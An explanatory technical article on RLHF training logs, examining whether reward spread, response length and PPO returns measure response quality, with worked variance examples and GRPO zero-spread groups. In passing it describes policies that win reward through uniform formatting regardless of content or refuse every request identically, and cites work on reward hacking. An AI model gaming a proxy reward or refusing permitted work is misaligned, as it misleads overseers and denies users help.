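# Reward spread, response length and PPO returns as measures of quality in RLHF

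## What RLHF trains, and the three numbers read from its logs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer collects comparisons between pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. OpenAI established the usual three-stage recipe with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and most people first encountered a model trained this way in ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

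During a run, the training software logs several dozen statistics, which the people running it use to decide whether to continue, stop or change a setting. They often draw conclusions about the model's responses from three of these statistics: the standard deviation of the reward, the average number of tokens per response (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the PPO return. The software computes all three without anyone reading a response, so interpreting them requires knowing how the training works.

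### The SFT model and the reward model

A language model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with an executive order, an internet gambling act and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, stops after a two-sentence reply.

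The first step towards the second kind of behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer takes prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses token by token, as in pretraining. RLHF starts from the resulting SFT model and usually keeps an unchanged copy of it as a reference model.

Next, the developer collects preferences by showing a labeller two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. The labeller was once always a person but may now be another AI model. Each comparison gives only a winner and a loser, but reinforcement learning needs a number, which the reward model supplies. Developers usually make the reward model by altering the SFT model so that it outputs a single number, the score, for a given prompt and response.

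To fit scores to comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired contests. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the labellers' actual choices, by minimising the average of −log P(winner beats loser) over all the pairs.

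This formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score for a given prompt would leave every prediction unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the comparisons do not determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another. In a sample from a summarisation run in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the reward model gave 3.92 to a summary of a post about an unwanted crush and 6.84 to a summary of a post about a mother's loud television. If both summaries were of the same post, the formula would predict a 95% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. The formula gives the 2.9-point gap no meaning when the posts are different, which matters for any statistic that pools scores across prompts.

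### Training against the score

Once the developer has an SFT model and a reward model, reinforcement learning can start. The model being trained is now called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing what to write. In each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

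The classic algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It makes a token more likely when the token led to more reward than a second network, the value model, had predicted, and it limits how far each update can shift the token probabilities. The reward can come from any source. An older edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the guide to PPO in the company's open-source library TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), noted that any function returning one value for a string would work, and gave the string's length as an example of a simple rule.

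If PPO pursued the score alone, the policy could drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a high score means little. RLHF therefore subtracts a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

penalised reward = score − β × Σ [log p(token) − log p_ref(token)]

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, p is the probability the policy gave each token, and p_ref is the probability the reference model would have given it. The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. TRL's current default is 0.05, so a response with a score of 4 and a sum of 10 has a penalised reward of 3.5. Hugging Face's older trainer applied the penalty at each token and added the whole score at the last token.

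In a newer method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to each prompt. GRPO rates each response by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, usually in units of the group's standard deviation. This comparison replaces PPO's value model. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes TRL's default settings, which leave out the KL penalty.

### Where the three numbers come from

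Many people know these numbers by names from the first PPO trainer in TRL. That trainer logged more than thirty quantities, and Hugging Face's *Logging* explained each in a line or so.

`env/reward_std` is the standard deviation of the scores over all the responses in a batch, across all prompts. The default batch held 128 responses. The prefix stands for "environment", which supplies the reward in games and robotics, as the reward model does in RLHF. `tokens/responses_len_mean` is the mean number of tokens per response. `ppo/returns/mean` is the average return over the tokens in the batch. A token's return is an estimate of the reward still to come between that token and the end of the response, which the trainer computes as advantage plus value.

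Hugging Face's documentation for version 0.4.7 put the reward's spread (`env/reward_std`), mean and histogram at the top of a short list of the most important values to watch. The company later rewrote the trainer and removed the old one in version 0.12. Its 2025 logging guide instead lists the mean score, the mean penalised reward and the KL penalty as the essential values for PPO.

By July 2026, the PPO trainer was in TRL's experimental module, where Hugging Face warns that anything may change or disappear in any release. Its documented metrics include scores, penalised reward, KL divergence, entropy (roughly, how random the policy's choices are) and checks on the size of the updates, but not reward spread, response length or returns. The closest metric to response length is a count of end-of-sequence markers, which gives some indication of how many responses ended properly. Hugging Face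 still listed the same metrics for version 1.12 in September 2026.

GRPO is one of the library's stable trainers, and two of the three numbers live on there under new names.

| Number | First PPO trainer | PPO trainer, July 2026 | GRPO trainer, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the reward | `env/reward_std` | not listed | `reward_std` |
| Average response length | `tokens/responses_len_mean` | not listed | `completions/mean_length` |
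| Mean return | `ppo/returns/mean` | not listed | not listed |

GRPO has no counterpart to the return because it has no value model to compute one with. Hugging Face specifies that `reward_std` covers the full batch, so it is again a pooled figure, not a per-group one. A separate entry, `frac_reward_zero_std`, gives the share of samples whose prompt's responses all received the same reward.

The shorter PPO list came with a rewrite of the whole trainer, so the missing numbers may have been left out for reasons unrelated to their value.

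Thinking Machines documents similar common metrics for its training service Tinker, including mean reward, mean generated tokens per turn and KL divergence. Anyone comparing two runs should first check which library and version produced each log, because entries with similar names may measure different things.

### Quality, and what stands in for it

Quality here means how good a response is by the standard the training is meant to serve. That standard is the judgement of a knowledgeable person for a summary or a piece of advice, and correctness for a sum or a computer program.

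Measuring quality directly during training is mostly too slow. Hugging Face's test of its PPO trainer, on summaries of Reddit posts, involved a million responses. At thirty seconds each, a human would need over 8,000 hours to read them, about four years of full-time work, and the responses must be scored before each update. So the developer uses a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and should rise and fall with the one that matters. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". The reward model imperfectly imitates the labellers' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what users would want on reflection. Reward spread and returns summarise the reward model's output, so they are one step further removed. Response length does not depend on the reward model's judgement of a given answer.

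The gap is narrower where software can check the answer. In maths and coding, the reward now often comes from a verifier, such as a program that runs tests, instead of a learned reward model (Hugging Face, *TRL v1.0*, 2026). Tests can still miss a bug, but they measure correctness much more directly than a prediction of somebody's preference does.

Developers who want evidence about quality usually gather it separately. After the Reddit run, Hugging Face used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to judge the summaries. It preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the SFT model's. This is better evidence than a rising reward because the judge was not involved in the training, though a language model's judgment is still a proxy for a human one. The trainer also prints sample responses for a person to check, ten times in a run by default. In practice, people rely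 heavily on the curves. Hugging Face complained in March 2026 that "training is still too often driven by vibes", with people persuading themselves that a run is working because the reward goes up and a few samples look better.

### What people infer from each number

People often take a low standard deviation of the reward as a sign of consistency. They reason that if the score tracks quality, closely bunched scores come from a model that answers about equally well every time, while widely spread scores come from one that answers some prompts very well and others very badly. Someone deploying a model to customers might accept a slightly lower average score in exchange for fewer bad answers. Hugging Face's guides do not make this claim about the spread. The guide for its first PPO trainer gave a desired direction for several metrics (reward up, KL divergence low, entropy high) but none for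 the spread.

People can read a rise in average response length as either greater helpfulness or more padding. Lambert contrasts two answers to a question about sleeping better. The first, from an early language model, is a single 24-word sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room. The second has more than a hundred words, with headings, lists, reasons for some of the tips and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. One reader will call the longer answer more helpful because it covers more and gives reasons, while another will find the same three tips and call the rest padding.

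Of the three numbers, the return has the strongest precedent as a measure of quality. In a video game, the return is the points still to be won, so an agent whose returns rise is playing better by the rules of the game. Hugging Face applied the same idea to RLHF when it described the mean return in its PPO log as "another indicator of model performance". Practitioners treat the closely related reward curve in much the same way. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay calls it the primary indicator of whether learning is happening, but warns that it takes much more care to interpret than the loss curve of supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, the points are the reward model's scores minus the KL penalty.

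## Reward standard deviation as a measure of consistency

A person who wants a consistent model may want it to answer equally well on every prompt, or to answer the same prompt equally well every time. A model can have either property without the other. The reward SD in a training log usually combines them in one number:

SD = √( (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here n is the number of responses, rᵢ is the score of one response and r̄ is the mean score. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives slightly larger values. The square of the SD is the variance, which is easier to analyse because it can be split into parts that sum to the total.

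### Spread between prompts and within them

When every prompt has the same number of responses, the law of total variance gives:

pooled variance = variance of the prompts' mean scores + average variance within a prompt

The between-prompt part is the variance of the mean scores, and it reflects how much the average score differs from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt part reflects how much scores vary when the policy answers the same prompt several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same decomposition to benchmark results, where the between-question part comes from some questions being harder than others.

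Suppose two policies each answer two prompts four times:

| | Scores on prompt A | Scores on prompt B | Between-prompt variance | Within-prompt variance | Pooled SD | Within-prompt SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Policy 2 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Policy 1 averages 1 on prompt A and 3 on prompt B. Both averages are one point from the overall mean of 2, so the between-prompt variance is 1. Its scores on each prompt stay within 0.2 of that prompt's average. Policy 2 averages 2 on both prompts, so all of its variance is within prompts. The pooled SDs are nearly equal, but when a user asks the same question twice, Policy 1's scores vary about one-seventh as much as Policy 2's.

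The pooled SD can also stay the same when a model becomes more consistent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a model answering true-or-false questions, with its chance of being right spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. At the normal sampling temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words), the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so the within-question variance falls to 0 and the between-question variance rises to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so the pooled SD is 0.5 whether the model often changes its answer or never does.

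With right-or-wrong rewards like these, the pooled SD gives no information beyond the mean. It equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers, so a policy that gets 10% of answers right and one that gets 90% right both have an SD of 0.3.

Whether a log can be used to separate within-prompt from between-prompt spread depends on the algorithm and the library. PPO needs only one response per prompt, which is too few to compute a within-prompt SD. GRPO samples a group of responses for each prompt, so the within-prompt SD can be computed, but TRL's `reward_std` is pooled across prompts. The *GRPO* guide for Swift, another training library, defines `reward_std` as the SD within each group, averaged over the groups, and lists a pooled SD for each separate reward function. For Policy 1, `reward_std` would be about 1 in TRL and about 0.15 in Swift.

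In real data, a large share of the variance in reward scores lies between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured this share for six reward models on HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings. It was between 34% and 64% for the models' scores and roughly zero for people's helpfulness ratings. On the older HelpSteer set, it was 26% for people's ratings and 45% to 65% for eighteen automatic scorers.

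*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for nine language models that answered 497 prompts five times each. Differences between prompts made up 44% of the variance in the judged utility of the responses. Models' strengths and weaknesses on individual prompts made up 24%, differences between the models' averages 7%, and variation between a model's repeated responses to the same prompt 25%. For a single model, the 7% does not apply, so about 73% of the remaining variance is between prompts and 27% is within them. A pooled SD computed on such data would mostly reflect the mix of prompts and how well the model does on each.

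### Why the between-prompt part is hard to interpret

Preference data do not determine the between-prompt part of the reward spread, because adding the same offset to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. That makes it an unreliable measure for someone who wants to know how evenly a model performs across prompts.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt alone, and shows that they lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. Collecting more comparisons does not help determine the offset, because each comparison is between responses to a single prompt.

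Suppose we subtract 2 from every score on prompt B in the example above and leave the scores on prompt A unchanged. Policy 1 now averages 1 on both prompts, and its pooled SD falls from 1.01 to 0.14. Policy 2 now averages 2 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, and its pooled SD rises from 1.00 to 1.41. The pooled SDs were nearly equal and now differ tenfold, although the within-prompt SDs are unchanged and the altered reward model fits the labellers' choices exactly as well as the original.

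A trained reward model's offset for each prompt need not be arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by selecting the top-scoring 30% of the HelpSteer responses twice, once by raw score and once after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. The subtraction left the order of responses within each prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the drop was at least 0.15 points. Their offsets evidently held some information about quality, even though the training objective didn't require it. The between-prompt part of the spread may therefore be meaningful for a given reward model, but checking this requires human ratings on a common scale.

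Reward scale is a separate problem that also affects the within-prompt SD. Doubling every score doubles every SD and makes the predicted preferences more lopsided, but it doesn't change the ranking of responses. Developers may also rescale scores before training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) notes that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by that constant. Doubling both the rewards and β therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged but doubles its reward SD. If one policy has an SD of 0.8 under one reward model and another has an SD of 1.6 under a different one, we can't tell from those figures which policy is more consistent.

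### Equal scores and equal answers

Even when the reward model, its offsets and its scale are all fixed, responses with a low within-prompt SD may contradict each other. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, one response may be yes and another no. If both are fluent and polite, a reward model that can't distinguish the correct answer may score each 3.1.

Different answers to the same prompt can have a reward SD of zero. Swift's guide uses the sample question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. If four responses choose 9.11 and four call the numbers equal, all eight are wrong and score 0. The guide, however, describes a reward SD of zero as meaning that there is almost no diversity in the answers to a prompt.

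Ties are also common when a language model does the scoring. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate each response ten times on a short numerical scale, and averaged the ratings. They tested the judges' accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Sonnet still gave both responses the same average in 36% of these pairs, and Haiku did so in 27%.

Poor behaviour can also give a low SD. A policy that refuses every request in the same words has a within-prompt SD of zero. A policy that formats every response with the same headings and bullet points may get similar scores because the reward model responds to the format regardless of the content. The SD can also be low because scores bunch near the top of the scale, as when a judge gives nearly every response nine out of ten or a test suite is too easy to catch mistakes. The mean score helps to distinguish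 uniformly good responses from uniformly bad ones, but only to the extent that the score tracks quality. A low SD is also not clearly desirable during training, since *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that higher reward variance goes with faster gains in reward.

A model trained for consistency through a single number can score well while still giving different advice to different people. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) tried to train a small Llama model to give men and women the same advice about jobs and investments. They rewarded it for answers with similar Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses its different symbols. Before training, the average entropy on job questions was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women, a difference that was not statistically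 significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). After training, it was 4.56 for both. But advice to become a nurse and advice to become an engineer can have the same entropy, so the result does not establish that the recommendations converged. The paper lists semantic similarity and factual overlap as measures to try next.

### Measuring consistency directly

To find out whether answers agree, somebody has to compare the answers. Researchers do this in several ways:

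| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | Final answers over repeated runs | Needs short answers with a fixed set of options |
| Stability under paraphrase | Answers to reworded versions of a question | Needs rewordings that really keep the meaning |
| Semantic entropy | The meanings of several sampled answers | Depends on the software that judges which answers mean the same |
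| Text similarity | Numerical representations of whole answers | Can rate a statement and its denial as similar |
| Lexical diversity | Words and phrases repeated across answers | Counts a change of wording as a difference |

Answer agreement is the simplest measure of consistency. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks a model each question five times and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer, so four matching answers out of five score 0.8. Other studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models played the same survey respondent ten times at a low temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash reached at least 0.97 on both survey items, while GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

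Long answers rarely match word for word, so researchers compare their meaning. To compute semantic entropy, they sample several answers to the same question, group the ones that mean the same, and calculate the entropy of the distribution across groups. Ten answers with the same meaning have zero entropy, however differently they are worded. Five "yes" answers and five "no" answers have an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two groups. A measure of lexical diversity could rank these two sets in the opposite order if the ten agreeing answers used varied language and the others differed only in "yes" and "no".

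Text similarity is easier to compute but harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model filled in the same 44-question form about one paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.66, but it was 0.92 for factual items such as the paper's reference. Open-ended questions allow more than one good answer, so lower similarity on them need not indicate a fault.

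Repeating a prompt and rewording it are also different tests, and *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) scores them separately. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) focused on rewording. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, then used automatic checks to remove paraphrases that stayed too close to the original wording or changed its meaning. On a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed 92–98% of the time that the two versions asked the same thing. Thirteen models then answered every version with random sampling turned off, so that any change in the answer came from the wording.

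Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but individual grades were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording (correct, incorrect or, on the factual sets, not attempted) differed from the most common grade across the versions. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting grades. On SimpleQA, a factual benchmark, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote over the versions, yet 14% of its grades had changed, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

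The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models were generally steadier, so current ones may do better. But the same cancellation can occur in other measures, including reward statistics. If a policy's scores on two prompts swapped between evaluations, the mean and pooled SD would not change.

None of these measures captures quality either. A model that gives the same wrong date every time is perfectly consistent.

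### Noise in the scorer

The reward model adds errors of its own. If a score is the sum of a response's quality q, on the reward model's scale, and an error e, then for one prompt:

Var(score) = Var(q) + Var(e) + 2 × Cov(q, e)

The covariance between response quality and the reward model's error is positive when the model overrates good responses more than bad ones, and negative when it overrates bad responses more. The within-prompt SD can therefore be high because of error alone, or low because errors offset real differences in quality.

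To see how large the errors might be, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data, about 50,000 preference pairs, and had them all score the same responses. The variance across the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. A variance of 4 is an SD of two points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with a two-point lead has an 88% chance of being preferred.

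Some of this disagreement could be harmless, since each model can have its own offset for a prompt. Banerjee and Gopalan also compared the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses, where offsets cancel, and found that the models still disagreed. That remaining disagreement could still reflect differences in scale. However, the ten models shared one frozen network and differed only in their final layer, so training them fully separately might have produced more disagreement.

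Rankings avoid both problems because adding an offset or changing the scale can't reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained reward models with identical settings, 15% to 19% of these response pairs changed order.

A developer using one reward model will not see its scoring errors in the log, because the model normally gives the same response the same score each time. An error therefore looks like a stable property of the response, and only a second scorer or a person can reveal it.

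Researchers also use "consistency" to describe the reward model rather than the policy. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test of this called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two similar prompts with different correct answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The reward model should score each answer higher with its own prompt than with the other.

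| | Picks the right response for a prompt | Picks the right prompt for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reward models based on LLaMA-7B | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Humans (estimate) | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The human figures come from three of the authors voting on 100 items. The reward models' result in the last column is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because picking a prompt for a response requires comparing scores across prompts, and the training data don't determine the offset between one prompt's scores and another's. But reward models are trained to pick a response for a prompt, and they were barely better than chance at that task.

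Newer reward models detect mismatched prompts much more reliably. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, the six main models scored a response higher with its own prompt than with a random one 88% to 99% of the time. Random prompts are an easier test than nearly identical ones, so these results don't measure how much of the earlier weakness remains.

### Standard errors and training seeds

The SD of the scores measures how much the scores of individual responses differ. The standard error of the mean measures how precisely a sample of responses estimates the average score. For independent responses it is SD/√n, so with an SD of 1 it is 0.09 for 128 responses and 0.04 for 512. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but leaves the SD about the same, so the smaller error bar does not mean the responses are more consistent.

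Several responses to one prompt are not independent, because an easy prompt raises all of their scores together. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a correction for this:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)(rⱼ − r̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different responses i and j to the same prompt. Policies 1 and 2 both have an ordinary standard error of 0.38 (dividing by n − 1). The correction raises it to 0.72 for Policy 1, whose responses to the same prompt tend to score high or low together, and lowers it to 0.13 for Policy 2. Two prompts are far too few for real use, but the adjustment can be large in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

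Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the error that comes from variation among responses to the same prompt. In Miller's true-or-false example, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds without adding more questions.

Running two policies on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise because prompt difficulty largely cancels. The reward model's arbitrary offsets largely cancel too. Wang illustrates the gain in precision with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores the pairing, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

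All of these errors concern a single trained policy, but retraining with another random seed gives a different policy. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports three GRPO runs that differed only in their seed and solved 66.0%, 65.2% and 62.7% of 1,319 school maths problems. The 95% confidence interval for the best run, 63.5% to 68.6%, covers uncertainty from the choice of problems but not from the choice of seed, and the worst run's score is below it.

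An evaluation needs enough seeds and enough prompts, because more of one cannot make up for too few of the other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a pilot in which one way of choosing training prompts beat a random choice by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points in three pairs of runs, each tested on 120 prompts. The paper treats this as three observations, not 360, because all the prompts in a run share one trained model. Conversely, Wang points out that rerunning training and testing on the same questions does not show how the results would change with other questions.

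Averaging over prompts, responses and seeds reduces all these uncertainties, but it does not remove the effect of the scoring method, which *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) classifies as a fixed choice. Scoring a thousand more responses with the same reward model will repeat its errors, so measuring the effect of those errors requires a different scorer.

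## Why training needs rewards that differ

A low within-prompt SD is good in a finished model if the scores are high, but it slows progress in a model that is still learning. Reinforcement learning makes better responses more likely and worse ones less likely, so if every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for favouring any of them. This is clearest in GRPO, which learns only by comparing responses to the same prompt.

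### Groups with identical rewards

GRPO gives response i in a group an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group SD)

Training makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a policy answers a maths problem eight times and gets six right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one an advantage of −1.73.

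If all eight answers are right, every numerator is zero and so is the SD, so the formula gives 0/0. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also gives zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight answers are wrong. In both cases the group contributes no reward gradient, so its rewards don't affect how the weights change. *ExTra* (2026) proves this for GRPO's full objective and notes that only the KL penalty remains, if there is one. TRL leaves the penalty out by default, so there the group has no effect on the weights, although it took as much compute to generate as any other.

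TRL can also divide by the SD of the whole batch, or skip the division. Either way, a group whose rewards are all equal still gets advantages of zero, because each reward minus the group mean is zero.

With pass/fail rewards, a policy that succeeds on a prompt with probability q has a reward variance of q(1 − q). This is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.0475 at q = 0.95. The chance that all G responses in a group get the same reward is

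q^G + (1 − q)^G

When a policy that succeeds with probability q samples eight responses to a prompt, all eight get the same reward, and so give no learning signal, in 0.8% of groups at q = 0.5, 66% at q = 0.95 and 92% at q = 0.99. The share is also 66% at q = 0.05, because groups in which every response fails give no signal either. Sampling sixteen responses instead of eight lowers the 66% to 44% but takes twice the compute.

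Groups with mixed results do not all count equally either, even though GRPO divides by the SD. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G answers are right, the update for that prompt is

update = √(k(G − k))/G × (average push towards the right answers − average push towards the wrong ones)

The factor in front is the standard deviation (SD) of the group's rewards. It comes from adding up the advantages in a group of G responses, which are (1 − k/G)/SD for each of the k right answers and −(k/G)/SD for each of the G − k wrong ones. For eight responses, the factor is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when seven are right and 0 when all eight are right. The proof covers pass/fail rewards and the first update on each batch, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

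Groups with no spread are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none. In groups of eight, 44% of the prompts would give no gradient, and in groups of 64, 17% would give none. The share of prompts that give no gradient also grows as training succeeds. In a simulated run that started from the same distribution of difficulty, it rose towards 100%.

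*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run that may have failed for this reason. The policy learned nothing from 30 prompts, each revisited about 80 times, but did learn from 1,000 prompts. The proposed explanation is that the policy soon refused a harmful request in all eight attempts and received full reward each time, so the prompt stopped contributing to training. The paper does not report how many groups had no spread in reward, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

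*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends watching the standard deviation of rewards and the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward (`frac_reward_zero_std` in TRL), instead of the loss. GRPO's loss can stay near zero while the policy is learning, because the advantages in each group sum to zero.

TRL's pooled `reward_std` does not show whether rewards differ within groups. If a policy always solves half of its prompts and never solves the other half, the pooled SD is 0.5, the highest possible value for pass/fail rewards, but no group provides any gradient. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide for training image generators with a form of GRPO, uses the average within-group SD, as Swift does. According to the guide, a decline in this average is an early warning, usually visible before the share of zero-spread groups jumps. The guide also describes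 a share that stays above 50% as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen difficulty. That threshold is not far from normal, since Llama 3.1 8B would start at 44% on Big-Math.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so close scores matter more in RLHF than equal ones. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton study the effect of close scores on policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. Their reward variance for a prompt is the square of the within-prompt SD over unlimited responses from the current policy. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent responses.

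Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model may score sensible essays ten points above gibberish, but that gap adds nothing to the variance if the policy never writes gibberish.

Their main theorem concerns the time it takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The theorem uses the variance of the reward model's scores for responses from the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time for a given gain ten times longer. The theorem holds whichever reward function measures the gain, so low variance also delays gains in true quality.

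A policy has a fixed amount of probability to distribute, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. If all the likely responses have similar rewards, shifting probability between them barely raises the average reward, and the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance also limits how fast the gradient can grow during training.

The bound guarantees slow progress when variance is low, but not fast progress when variance is high. Its constant depends on the maximum response length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights, so the formula cannot predict how many steps a real run will need. The proof also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

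A further theorem compares variance with accuracy, the usual benchmark measure of how often a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly. The theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training can take arbitrarily long with a perfectly accurate reward model and be fast with an almost completely inaccurate one.

Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A reward model that scores them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 ranks every pair correctly, but training on those scores barely changes the policy. A reward model that scores them 1, 0 and 0.01 ranks the last two in the wrong order but pushes the policy strongly towards the best response. The proof uses a more extreme reward model, which scores one good response far above the rest and ranks all the others in reverse order of quality. Training with it is fast if the starting policy has a reasonable chance of writing that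 good response.

This theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every possible response. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. Accuracy is still useful, and if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal because only the ranking matters.

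GRPO partly avoids the problem of close scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. But this division magnifies the reward model's errors as much as the real differences. Razin and colleagues raise a similar concern about multiplying every reward by a constant, though doing so did not change the results in their preliminary tests.

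### The Pythia experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true quality of many thousands of responses. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. Their starting policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM to relabel the preferences in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, then trained reward models on 80% of it and kept the other 8,284 prompts for reinforcement learning.

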